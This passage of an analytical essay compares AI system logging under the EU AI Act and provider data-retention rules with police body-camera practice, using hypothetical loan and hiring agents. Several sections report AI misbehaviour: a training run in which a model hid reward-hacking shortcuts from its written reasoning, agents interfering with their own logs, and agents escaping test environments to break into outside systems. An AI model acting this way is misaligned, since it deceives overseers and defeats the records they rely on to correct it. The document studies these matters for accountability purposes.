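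This removes two of the weaknesses in the AI Act's approach, because regulators chose which events to log and the system cannot run unrecorded. The same condition would be technically simple to apply to a hiring system, which could be blocked from ranking applicants whenever its log was unavailable.

An off switch is easier to forbid when the record contains little. A car's crash recorder covers only seconds and stores no sound or pictures from inside the car. A full log of a hiring system, including every CV, contains more than that but less than the footage from an always-on police camera.

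### One hiring system after six months

Suppose a supermarket chain in Belgium buys software to sort job applications. The software company first put the product on the market in January 2028, so the new rules apply. It runs on the software company's servers and sends each CV to a language model operated by a third company. The software scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter interviews the highest scorers. On 1 March 2028 the recruiter rejects an applicant with a score of 41.

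Under the Act, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can fall outside the high-risk group, unless it profiles people. The software company cannot use this exception, because scoring candidates on their work history is profiling.

On 1 September 2028, six months after the rejection, the position would be roughly as follows:

| Record | Must it still exist? | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
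| Technical documentation, including the instructions for use | Yes, for ten years after the product went on the market | Software company |
| The automatic log for 1 March, with whatever events the provider chose | Yes | Whoever controls it: here the software company, and perhaps the supermarket too |
| The version of the software and its settings | Probably, because the log must help to identify substantial modifications | Same as the log |
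| The applicant's CV and score | Arguably, because it is hard to check for discrimination without them | Same as the log |
| The text sent to the language model and its written reasoning | No express duty | Model company or software company, if either stored it |
| Who reviewed the score, and for how long | No express duty outside biometric identification | Supermarket, if anyone |

The fourth row is likely to cause the most argument. The software company could claim that it monitors discrimination through aggregate figures, such as the average scores of men and women, and doesn't need individual scores once it has calculated those figures. An authority could reply that aggregate figures would not reveal a problem affecting a small group, such as applicants who took a year off because of illness. The wording of Article 12 allows both positions, but the finished standard may rule one out.

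The applicant should at least know that the software was involved, because Article 26(11) requires the supermarket to tell her. But if she complains in October, the companies may already have deleted the log. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring system, particularly if national law gives rejected applicants longer to bring a discrimination claim. Winning would show that the companies broke the rule, but it would not recover her score.

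The Act would not require any of the records in the table if the software company had sold one copy before 2 December 2027 and left the design unchanged.

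## Who can stop or thin the record of an AI system

Since the AI Act requires companies to keep only the logs under their control, it matters which company controls which part of the system. Suppose the bank's engineers built the loan agent, run it on servers rented from a cloud company, and send each application to a language model that another company operates. Loan officers see the recommendation on a screen and confirm or overrule it. Each party can stop or thin the record of a refused loan, often without the others noticing.

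| Layer | Who holds the switch | How the record could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The bank's developers | Nobody wrote code to log messages between agents |
| The settings | The bank's engineers | The log keeps only errors, or one application in ten |
| The cloud host | The bank's account administrator and the cloud company | Storage deletes the log after two weeks |
| The model provider | The provider, under its contract with the bank | The provider stores no prompts or outputs |
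| The end user | The loan officer | She does the work in a personal account |

### The agent's software and its settings

A language model only produces text. The software around it reads that text, carries out the tool calls and writes the log, so the developers of that software decide which events it records. When the loan agent hands the payslips to the document-checking agent, the software could log only that the check failed. Changing a setting later would not recover the reason, because the software never recorded it. An agent with enough access to the machine it runs on might also interfere with its log.

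The provider's copy may not supply what is missing, because many tools run on the customer's systems. With some tools from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the model requests an action, such as running a command or taking a screenshot, and the customer's software performs it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *API and data retention*, the screenshots and files involved stay in the customer's environment. The provider receives only what the customer's software sends back to the model. If that software shortens a long credit report to "no missed payments", the provider's copy lacks the rest of the report.

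Once the agent is in use, an engineer can thin its log by changing a setting. Most logging software ranks entries by severity and keeps only those above a chosen level. Companies have a reason to set the level high, since many logging services charge by volume. If the level were set to "error", the bank's log would contain nothing about the refused loan, because every component worked.

Sampling can remove more of the record than engineers expect. If the bank logs one application in ten at random, any disputed refusal has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the log. But some software samples single entries instead of whole applications. The loan log in the first section has nine entries. Even if the software keeps 90 per cent of entries, each chosen independently, the log keeps all nine for only 39 per cent of applications (0.9⁹). The bank could instead wait until each decision is complete,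 then keep every refusal and a sample of the approvals.

Redaction software replaces personal details with placeholders before it saves an entry. In the loan log, the finding about the employer's name would become "[company] differs from [company]". An investigator could no longer tell that the two names belonged to one firm that had changed its name.

A thinned log may still satisfy an auditor who checks only whether the bank keeps logs. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that organisations which comply with the rules on paper often cannot reconstruct a decision after it goes wrong. Solozobov scored four kinds of system on six types of information an investigator would need, such as the logic of the decision and any human override. Systems that apply fixed rules supply five of the six by design. AI agents supply none fully, because the decision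 and its evidence are spread over several agents and companies. The scores come from an analysis of typical designs, not measurements of working systems, so they suggest where to expect gaps but not how common the gaps are.

### The cloud host

A bank may store its AI system's log with a cloud company, under rules that the bank's account administrator sets. An administrator who cuts the retention period from a year to two weeks deletes most of the log without opening it.

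The host may also hold the record of what the model received. A bank can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, any retained prompts and outputs stay with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic holds them for Claude Platform on AWS, which customers also reach through Amazon. So an investigator who knows only that the bank uses Claude through Amazon doesn't know which company to ask.

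The services that an agent contacts keep records too. The credit bureau in the loan example has its own entry for the request at 09:14:05, and the bank cannot delete that entry. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat these services as a separate layer of an agent deployment, below the user, the deployer, the main agent and its helper agents. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace each important action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person had authorised, and contest it afterwards. The bureau's entry would prove that the agent had handled the application, much as a dispatch record proves that a police call took place, but it would not explain the refusal.

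### What a provider keeps under zero data retention

The provider's servers process every prompt the agent sends, so the provider could keep a second copy. Some customers don't want it to, because their prompts contain payslips, patient notes or confidential source code. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after returning the response, with certain exceptions.

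According to its help pages, Anthropic approves such arrangements only for some business customers. They cover programs that call the model directly, and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when it is used under commercial terms. They do not cover the Free, Pro, Max or Team plans, or the ordinary chat window in Claude Enterprise. A customer that sets up a new organisation under the same account has to make the arrangement again.

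Even customers who qualify leave some data behind:

| What the customer does | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary request | Results of its safety classifiers, but no prompt or output |
| Sends a batch of requests for later processing | The data, for 29 days |
| Lets the model run code on Anthropic's servers | The data, for up to 30 days |
| Uploads a file for reuse | The file, until the customer deletes it |
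| Runs an agent that Anthropic hosts | The transcript, until the customer deletes it |
| Sends something that Anthropic flags as a breach of its usage policy | Possibly the prompts and outputs, for up to two years |

A safety classifier is a program that checks prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. It would not help the loan applicant, because wrongly refusing a loan does not break the usage policy and nothing would flag it.

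If the agent uploads her payslips as files for reuse, Anthropic, the provider, keeps them until the bank deletes them, but it keeps no copy if the agent sends them inside an ordinary request. This technical choice has nothing to do with how serious the decision was.

Records of activity can also be kept longer than records of content. For organisations that use its compliance tools, Anthropic keeps a feed of account activity for six years, but keeps the chats for as long as the organisation chooses. Years later, an investigator might learn that a loan officer used the chatbot on a certain day but not what she asked it. A body camera's event log can likewise be kept longer than its video.

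### The exception for the most capable models

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the 5.2 versions of both, added in November. Anthropic or the cloud host keeps these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. On Anthropic's own platform, a customer turns retention on separately for each workspace, a division of its account. A bank could therefore have its prompts and outputs kept for 30 days in one project but not in another that uses an older model.

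Anthropic's reason is that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and checking requests one at a time can miss the pattern. Criminals also use login details stolen from legitimate customers, and this is hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic.

Some customers had privacy or legal obligations that made it hard to let Anthropic hold the monitoring data. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers, under which customers keep the data in cloud storage they control (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). It flags possible misuse, which the customer's own staff then investigate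 (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026).

Observers disagree about whether the beta still counts as zero retention. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, says it does, which is true of Anthropic's servers. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had argued in August that such a plan would not restore zero retention, because a copy must still exist somewhere.

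The new location matters a good deal to who holds the off switch. A company with a stolen password wants to catch the thief, so it has good reason to keep the data and read the alerts, but a company whose own managers are misusing the model has less reason to do either.

For now, eligible customers may use the three Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications. Anthropic doesn't store these requests, so it can't search them later for patterns, but it still checks each request as it arrives and can withdraw the exception.

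Thirty days would be too short for many complaints anyway. An applicant who complained after five weeks would probably find the provider's copy gone, and the bank could not rely on that copy to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period.

When an Anthropic reviewer opens a retained conversation, a separate log records the access, and the company says reviewers cannot suppress or change the entry. This is nearly the opposite of a body-worn camera, which the officer wearing it can switch off. Anthropic runs the log, so the company itself can presumably still turn it off.

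### Models on the deployer's own machines

The bank could also run a model itself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The bank's prompts then never reach the developer, so the developer cannot check them for misuse or give them to an authority that asks. The bank controls every record of the refusal except the credit bureau's entry and the applicant's letter.

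The extreme case is an agent on somebody's personal computer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the computer's user is provider, deployer and overseer all at once, whereas the logging rules seem to assume that a separate provider controls the log. Zhang's prototype records an agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot edit. A user with full administrator rights can still stop the recorder or rebuild the log with different contents, and Zhang excludes this case from the prototype's guarantees.

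If the bank runs the model on its own machines, it could still log every request in full, without sending customers' data to anyone else. It could also store the exact weights, so that an investigator could run the same version years later, when a provider might have withdrawn it. But no outside company would have a copy of the record to compare with the bank's.

### Work on personal accounts

A loan officer can keep work out of the log without changing any settings. For example, she can photograph an applicant's payslips, upload them to a chatbot on her own phone and ask whether a mismatched name matters, then confirm the refusal in the bank's system. The bank's log will have all its usual entries and no sign that she used the chatbot.

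The chatbot's provider may well have a record. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs from consumer accounts, so it could be storing the payslips from her personal account while storing nothing from the bank's official one. But because the account is hers, the bank cannot search it and may not know it exists. JPMorgan similarly could not produce messages it had never collected from employees' phones.

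If staff handle whole cases with personal chatbots, an auditor can find the gap in the log by comparing it with the decision letters. Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications. The agent handles and logs 9,000, and staff assess the other 1,000. The log then records everything the agent did but covers only 90 per cent of the bank's decisions.

That comparison would not catch the officer who only asked a chatbot on her phone for advice, because her case has both a letter and a log. Her eleven-second approval might mean she barely looked at the file, or that she had already examined it elsewhere. Blocking chatbots on the bank's computers would not help either, since the phone was her own.

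### Reasoning that leaves things out

A log, such as a model's written reasoning, can also become less informative even when no entries are missing. In October 2026, Google published figures on how a training mistake had changed what a model wrote in its reasoning.

The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and concern a small training run that was not part of any released Google model. A model in training earns points for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the points without doing the work, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google accidentally applied its penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

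During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have left about 11 unmentioned at first and 46 later. These counts are rough because the 26 per cent refers to signs of shortcuts, not confirmed cases. Still, anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

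In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this compares only two runs.

Other training choices may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat in training. Models trained with a common penalty for departing from their earlier behaviour still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

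Some newer models may also put less of their reasoning into words. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning (Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026)).

The closest police equivalent to a model leaving something out of the bank's log is an officer muting a body camera, the most common violation in Suffolk County's complaint files. A muted video still counts as a recording, but anyone who plays it notices the silence. A reader of the bank's log would have no such sign that anything was missing. The omission might come from a training error the developer made months before the bank bought access.

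Tool-call entries are better evidence because ordinary software writes them when it carries out the action. The entry about the employer's name would exist no matter what the model wrote afterwards. An investigator should treat the written reasoning as the model's account and check it against the tool calls.

### Which police findings carry over

A police officer wearing a body camera is recorded by it and also controls it. The bank's log covers an agent and a loan officer, and neither normally controls it. The trials on use of force therefore have little bearing on AI logs. They measured how officers and suspects behave when a camera may be running, and some of the officers chose whether to record during a tense encounter. An engineer who sets a log level without that pressure faces a different kind of decision, and the agent's conduct does not depend on how stressed the engineer is.

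The bank itself still has a conflict of interest, because it controls the log and would also have to answer the applicant's complaint. In this respect it is more like a police department than an officer. The audits suggest that a department's choices matter. In Atlanta, far more calls had a video after the department issued more cameras and bought better ones. A bank's choice of software and default settings probably matters at least as much, because its staff have no button to press.

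Like a police officer wearing a camera, the loan officer may still work more carefully because she knows the log records how long she spends on a file. The camera trials give conflicting evidence on whether being recorded has this effect.

Most innocent explanations for a gap in police video also don't hold for software. An agent has no battery to charge and is never too busy to start recording. Storing text is also cheap, since a page takes a few kilobytes, while an hour of video often takes a gigabyte or more. The findings about forgetful or inexperienced officers hardly apply, so a single missing entry in an otherwise complete log deserves more suspicion than a missing police video.

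But the log is full of private information about other people, such as a letter explaining that an applicant fell behind on her rent during a divorce. The bank can cite privacy as a respectable reason to record less, and can do so in every case, whereas a flat body camera battery affects one officer for one shift.

The auditors' method works despite this difference. To find decisions that the agent never logged, an auditor needs a list from another source, such as the decision letters or the credit bureau's records.

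One setting can turn off logging for thousands of AI systems at once, whereas police officers each switch their own cameras on and off. Suppose 1,000 bank branches use the loan agent. If each branch's log fails independently in 1 per cent of months, about ten branches have a gap in a typical month, and an auditor soon learns the failure rate. If all the branches share a configuration that fails in 1 per cent of months, the logs are complete for about eight years on average and then all stop together. The long-run share of missing logs is 1 per cent in both cases, but with a shared configuration, a year of complete logs gives an auditor little reassurance about this month. Anthropic's retention rules changed on a similar scale. In June, one decision required a 30-day copy from every customer that wanted to use its most capable models, and in September the company let eligible customers do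 without one.

A shared setting also makes some gaps easier to find. In the police example, an auditor needed a large sample because officers recorded some force incidents and missed others. If a setting drops every refusal from the bank's log, looking up one refusal is enough to reveal the gap. The bank's supervisor could check one decision of each kind and repeat the check whenever the bank changes its configuration. Finding gaps that affect only some refusals, such as those caused by random sampling, would still require a larger sample.

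### The case against the comparison

A critic could argue that body cameras are the wrong model for AI logs. Once a camera is running, it records the scene whatever the officer thinks or later writes, so an investigator can check the officer's account against the video. This is why so much of the police debate is about turning the camera on and off. An AI log contains only what somebody designed it to contain, and part of it is text written by the system under investigation. In Google's training run, an always-on log would have preserved every word of the reasoning, but a reader would still have missed more than a third of the shortcuts at the end of the run without also examining the solutions.

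On this view, the comparison with body cameras does harm because it encourages regulators to look for a person who turned off the log. Often there will be no such person, either because nobody specified that the missing entry should be recorded or because three companies each hold a fragment that none of them can match with the others. The brokers' archives would then be a better precedent, since a broker keeps records of its own business under a rule that specifies what it must keep.

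The critic is right about the force trials, and right that banning deactivation achieves little while nobody has defined what the log should contain. But somebody still chooses what goes into it. If the bank leaves messages between agents out of its log, it makes the same kind of choice as a police department that exempts a type of encounter from recording, and it may benefit from the gap in the same way. Auditors in Victoria, Atlanta and Philadelphia could estimate how much police footage was missing by comparing recordings with independent lists of events, whereas the Wall Street fines established that bankers' messages had gone unrecorded, but not what share.

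## Permitted gaps and the privacy case for them

An auditor who finds a police video missing has to check whether the officer was required to record. Police rules forbid or excuse recording in many situations, usually to protect somebody's privacy, and AI laws contain similar exceptions. Many of these exceptions are easy to defend, but they also give an officer or a company a respectable excuse for a gap that suits them.

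### Who wants the camera off

A woman reporting a rape may not want a video of her account to exist. Defence lawyers could obtain it, and Stanley points out that some American states' open-records laws do not protect the privacy of routine footage. A witness to a shooting may fear retaliation if the wrong person learns who spoke to the police. In 2015 the ACLU published a model bill under which crime victims, anonymous tipsters and people at home could ask an officer to turn the camera off. At home, the right applied only if the officer had no warrant and there was no emergency.

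Police leaders also wanted exceptions for victims and witnesses. In 2014 PERF recommended that officers get a victim's consent before recording an interview. The disagreement is mostly about who decides whether to record. The ACLU's bill lets the person being filmed decide, whereas the January 2025 version of Tempe, Arizona's body camera policy leaves the decision to the officer. In Tempe, an officer may consider stopping if a victim or witness refuses to be recorded, but no member of the public can require it. The officer may also stop at a suspect's request in return for cooperation. That exception is riskier, because the suspect may later claim that the officer threatened him once the camera was off.

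Tempe bans recording in some cases. Officers may not film known informants or undercover colleagues, who could be in danger if the video leaked. Officers also may not record in hospitals unless they are dealing with a suspect or following up an investigation.

Officers want privacy too. Tempe keeps cameras off in locker rooms, break rooms and pre-shift meetings, and bars supervisors from browsing videos just to find misconduct. Stanley doubts that restrictions on viewing are enough, because people who know they are being recorded are seldom reassured by a promise that nobody will watch.

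Police unions have taken such disputes to court. In 2016 no officer in Boston volunteered for a camera pilot, and when the commissioner assigned cameras anyway, the patrol officers' union argued that he had broken an agreement to keep it voluntary. A judge refused to stop the pilot. New York City's largest police union sued in 2018 over the release of footage, arguing that state law protected it as part of officers' personnel records. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2019.

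Some civil rights groups worry more about the archive as a whole than about any one video. A coalition of 34 organisations, including the NAACP, endorsed Upturn's *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras*, which warn that cameras could intensify surveillance of heavily policed communities of colour. Face recognition makes this worse, because police could use it to identify passers-by in footage of an old traffic stop. Stanley would ban such searches and have most footage deleted without anyone watching it.

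The national ACLU no longer asks officers to record every public encounter, but the ACLU of Southern California wants them to do so with very limited exceptions. It also wants any permission to stop recording to be given on camera.

### Three hours in a Tempe emergency room

In December 2022, Tempe police arrested Noor Jehangir on suspicion of shoplifting and took her to hospital during a drug-related medical episode. According to KGUN 9's *Tempe police officers removed body cameras*, she was handcuffed to a bed and kept rolling out of her gown. Officers Marra Guajardo and Daniel East first tried to cover her with a sheet, then took off their cameras and set them in a corner facing her, where they recorded her exposed body for three hours. Prosecutors later dropped all charges, and her lawyer says the shop's video would have proved her innocent.

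Guajardo, who was training East, said she routinely put her camera down in hospitals to avoid filming material from other investigations on her laptop. She was protecting confidential information about those investigations, not about the patient. She agreed that she could have pointed the camera elsewhere. A rule required officers to avoid recording exposed areas of the body "when possible", but neither officer knew about it.

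The department found no violation. It argued that its policy covered where officers should wear a camera but did not address taking one off, and that moving the cameras away had limited the exposure. It also defended the decision to keep recording as a way to protect everyone involved.

That last argument has some force. A handcuffed woman in the middle of a medical crisis is at the mercy of the officers guarding her, and she might badly need a record if one of them hurt her. But sound alone, or a camera pointed at the officers, would have preserved much of that evidence without showing her naked. Tempe's 2025 policy suggests switching to audio-only recording as an option for victims and witnesses, and officers could do the same for a patient.

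Jehangir sued in 2024. The judge found that, on the facts she alleged, the officers' conduct "was not reasonably justified", but dismissed the case under qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Biscobing (2026) reports in *Appeals Court weighs unprecedented case after Tempe PD recorded mostly-naked woman* that her appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 the department banned officers from taking off their cameras and using them as stationary recorders, according to Biscobing (2026) in *Tempe changes body camera policy after ABC15 report*. That ban alone would not stop an officer from filming a naked patient with a chest-worn camera.

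### How an auditor can check a gap

A permitted gap is easier to check if the officer has to explain it. Tempe's rules vary a good deal in this respect:

| Reason for the gap | Who decides | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| Victim or witness refuses | Officer | Reason spoken on the recording and noted in the report |
| Officer mutes the sound to consult a colleague | Officer | Spoken warning, if the officer can manage it |
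| Known informant or undercover officer | Nobody, since recording is banned | None specified |
| Tactical operation by plain-clothes officers | Tactical commander | None specified |
| Plain-clothes officer excused from the camera policy | Lieutenant or higher | Approval |

Stanley would not allow the gap for tactical operations and wants cameras to stay on in every SWAT raid. He would also require officers to record a resident's request to turn the camera off, so that they can't invent one afterwards.

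An auditor can test an officer's explanation if it is on file. Suppose an officer stops recording at 10:12 and says a victim has asked for privacy. The auditor can check whether the report mentions a victim, whether another officer's video shows her there, and whether the camera came back on when the interview ended. If the officer then arrested somebody at 10:40 with the camera still off, the victim's request does not justify leaving the arrest unrecorded. An explanation on file may be false, but it is harder to change later. In Philadelphia's 24th District, officers seldom gave a reason when they stopped too early, so the auditors could rarely have made these checks.

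For some exceptions, a note in a restricted file is safer than a spoken reason. An officer who announces that he is about to meet an informant, for example, puts that secret on the recording.

Data from other devices can expose an unexplained gap in camera footage. Two fired Phoenix officers are accused of turning off their cameras during a violent traffic stop and failing to report the force they used. Stun gun data and location records revealed the stop, according to *Fired Phoenix officers' violent traffic stop revealed by taser, GPS data* (Spector, 2026).

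Tempe's routine review would probably miss such cases. Each month, the software picks one video per employee, between 5 and 20 minutes long, for a supervisor to watch. The supervisor can mark it as started late, but the list of possible findings has no entry for a recording that stopped early or went silent without explanation. The length limit would also exclude a three-hour video like the one of Jehangir. Supervisors separately check whether each officer activates the camera as often as expected. This may reveal an officer who seldom records, but not whether a particular gap was lawful.

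ABC15, a Phoenix television station, found that the police in neighbouring Mesa and the Maricopa County Sheriff's Office do not let officers mute their cameras. Officers there have to stop recording or step away to talk privately.

### Immigration officers without cameras

Exceptions like these matter only if officers have cameras. In early 2026, most officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had none.

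In January, federal immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Customs and Border Protection officers recorded Pretti's death, and their footage contradicted the government's first account, according to NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now*. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, promised to deploy cameras "rapidly" across the country (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026, *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty*).

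ICE already had an activation policy, which since February 2025 had required officers to record arrests, search warrants and emergency responses. But officials told Congress in February 2026 that the agency had 3,000 cameras for 13,000 officers, and its St Paul office, which serves Minneapolis, had none on site that winter. If every officer made the same number of arrests and those with cameras recorded 90 per cent of theirs, an audit of only those officers would have found a 90 per cent recording rate, but ICE would have had video of about 21 per cent of all arrests.

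The shortage was partly the result of a budget decision. The Jerusalem Post reported that the administration had asked Congress to freeze the camera programme's expansion and cut its staff from 22 to three for the 2026 budget year. Congress instead provided $20 million for cameras, but lawmakers could not agree to require ICE to buy or use them. Bustillo (2026) noted in January that the House version of the bill required only that the money be spent.

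In July, ICE officers shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Houston and Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero in Maine. There is no body camera video of either shooting. ICE said the officers were not wearing cameras, but *ICE Officers at Maine Shooting Scene Were Wearing Body Cameras* (Loftus, 2026) cites four sources who said those in Maine had cameras they could not turn on. ICE announced in September that it had enough cameras for everyone. Later that month, an officer without one shot a Venezuelan delivery driver in Austin, according to CBS News' *ICE officer who shot Venezuelan man in Texas*.

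More cameras will not necessarily give the public more evidence. The Associated Press's *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency's* (2026) describes a policy under which ICE promptly releases video of a death or serious injury only if doing so serves the agency's "best interests". The director can also withhold the video indefinitely. The ACLU warns that without good rules, cameras "can be worse than nothing", because agencies can use the footage as they like.

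In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended cameras that start when an officer draws a weapon or turns on a siren. ICE refused on privacy grounds (Santana, 2026, *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate*). The argument has some basis, since an officer may draw a gun in somebody's bedroom. But ICE's own policy already requires recording during arrests and searches, so the camera should already be on in most of these situations.

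### What data protection law requires AI logs to leave out

Privacy law limits AI logs more directly than it limits police cameras in most American states. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. They must also delete or anonymise the data when they no longer need it for that purpose.

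In the loan example, the applicant's bank statements might show payments to a clinic, a trade union and a mosque. The agent reads them to check her income. Its log needs to show which statements it read and what it concluded, but it does not need a second copy. The bank could instead log a hash of each statement, a short code computed from the statement that would change if anyone altered it. An investigator could then confirm that the statements in the application file are the ones the agent saw. The investigator loses no evidence, provided the bank keeps the application file for as long as the log.

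Minimisation does not excuse a company from a logging duty, because the GDPR lets organisations process data when the law requires it. But the AI Act seldom specifies which events to log, so a bank and a regulator can disagree about what is necessary. The possible fines also give companies a reason to log less. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limits for breaking the AI Act's logging duties are €15 million and 3 per cent.

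The bank's log also exposes its employees. It shows that loan officer 27 spent eleven seconds on a refusal, and a manager could use such entries to rank staff by speed. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A council might accept the log on condition that managers open it only to investigate a complaint, much as Tempe stops supervisors from browsing videos. But if nobody complains, managers will not notice that one officer approves everything in eleven seconds.

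Users may have the most privacy to lose, since people ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and failing marriages. These conversations reveal much more about them than police camera footage reveals about a passer-by.

### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, deletion would remove relevant evidence more often than ordinary conversations, as happens when police officers selectively turn off their body cameras.

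Until then, OpenAI normally erased a deleted chat within 30 days. The order from Magistrate Judge Ona Wang applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. According to OpenAI, it covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers who used its API without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June.

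OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. It still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then fought over a separate sample of older conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, because it estimated that 99.99 per cent, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case. The publishers wanted all 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

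The publishers had a good statistical reason. Two thousand chats selected by search could show that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced articles, but not how often, and OpenAI would have chosen the search terms. The loss of privacy is harder to judge. Software can remove a name or phone number, but someone who describes her job, her town and her illness may still be recognisable. The lawyers who receive the chats must keep them confidential, which reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

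The case gives companies a reason to store less. OpenAI could preserve a chat that a user had deleted because its servers still held a copy, but the order did not cover customers with zero data retention. A bank worried about future lawsuits may therefore prefer a contract under which nobody has the record.

### Systems outside the AI Act

The AI Act, like the rules on ICE's cameras, leaves out some organisations and activities. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of EU member states, and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. An army may still log how its targeting software picks targets, but the Act does not require it to, and a civilian regulator cannot use the Act to demand the log. If the maker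 sells the same system to a police force, the Act applies to the police version.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Without this exclusion, a university group might have to meet the rules for a finished product before its first experiment. The usual justification is that an experiment does not affect the public.

That justification looks weak when an experiment reaches other people's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into outside systems. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the research exclusion meant the Act did not cover such tests.

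The wording gives these lawyers a reasonable case. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned hospital trial better than an agent that escapes from a simulation. But the exclusion applies only before a product goes on the market, so it is less help to a company testing a model it already sells. Researchers who rely on the exclusion must also obey other EU law. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models start with the main training run, well before release.

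If the lawyers are right, the Act would not require a log of the test in which a developer first discovers that its agent can break into other companies' systems. The developer probably keeps one anyway, because it needs to study the result. But the company whose system was broken into may have only its own server records, and no right under the Act to see the developer's log.

### Keeping a record without exposing everyone in it

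Police departments and AI companies have several ways to protect people's privacy without leaving the recorder off. Each makes some later investigation harder.

| Method | Main protection | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything, restrict access | Few people can look | Safety from theft, court orders and later changes to the rules |
| Keep only metadata | Nobody can read what people said | The reasons for a decision |
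| Encrypt, and give another party the key | The company storing the record cannot read it | Routine monitoring, and the whole record if the key is lost |
| Delete early by default | The archive stays small | Evidence for late complaints and slow patterns |

Restricting access keeps the most evidence, and it works best if a separate log records who opened each file. But it protects privacy only while the rules stay in force. OpenAI, for example, had promised to delete users' data, but a court suspended that promise.

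Metadata, such as times, tool names and who approved a step, can reveal a lot. In the loan log, it would show how long the human check took and that the agent consulted a document-checking agent, but not that the problem was a changed company name, which is what the applicant needs to know. Metadata can also expose private information, such as that somebody opened a debt-advice chatbot at 3 a.m., even if the conversation isn't recorded.

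The protection encryption gives depends on who holds the key. Stanley wants footage in cloud storage encrypted so that the storage company cannot watch it, but the police department still can. To limit the bank's power over its loan log, the bank, its supervisor and a consumer group could each hold one part of the key, with any two parts enough to open a disputed file. This would stop the bank from browsing the log to time its staff, but also from watching for errors in the agent's reasoning. The bank could still delete the encrypted files, or leave things out before encrypting them, unless someone else held a copy and checked what went in.

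Early deletion needs exceptions for the records most likely to matter. Stanley would delete routine police video within weeks but automatically keep any that shows force, a detention or an arrest, or that leads to a complaint. Anyone in a video could also ask the department to keep it, and he wants the retention period published so that people know how long they have to ask. Tempe deletes video after 200 days if it has no further use.

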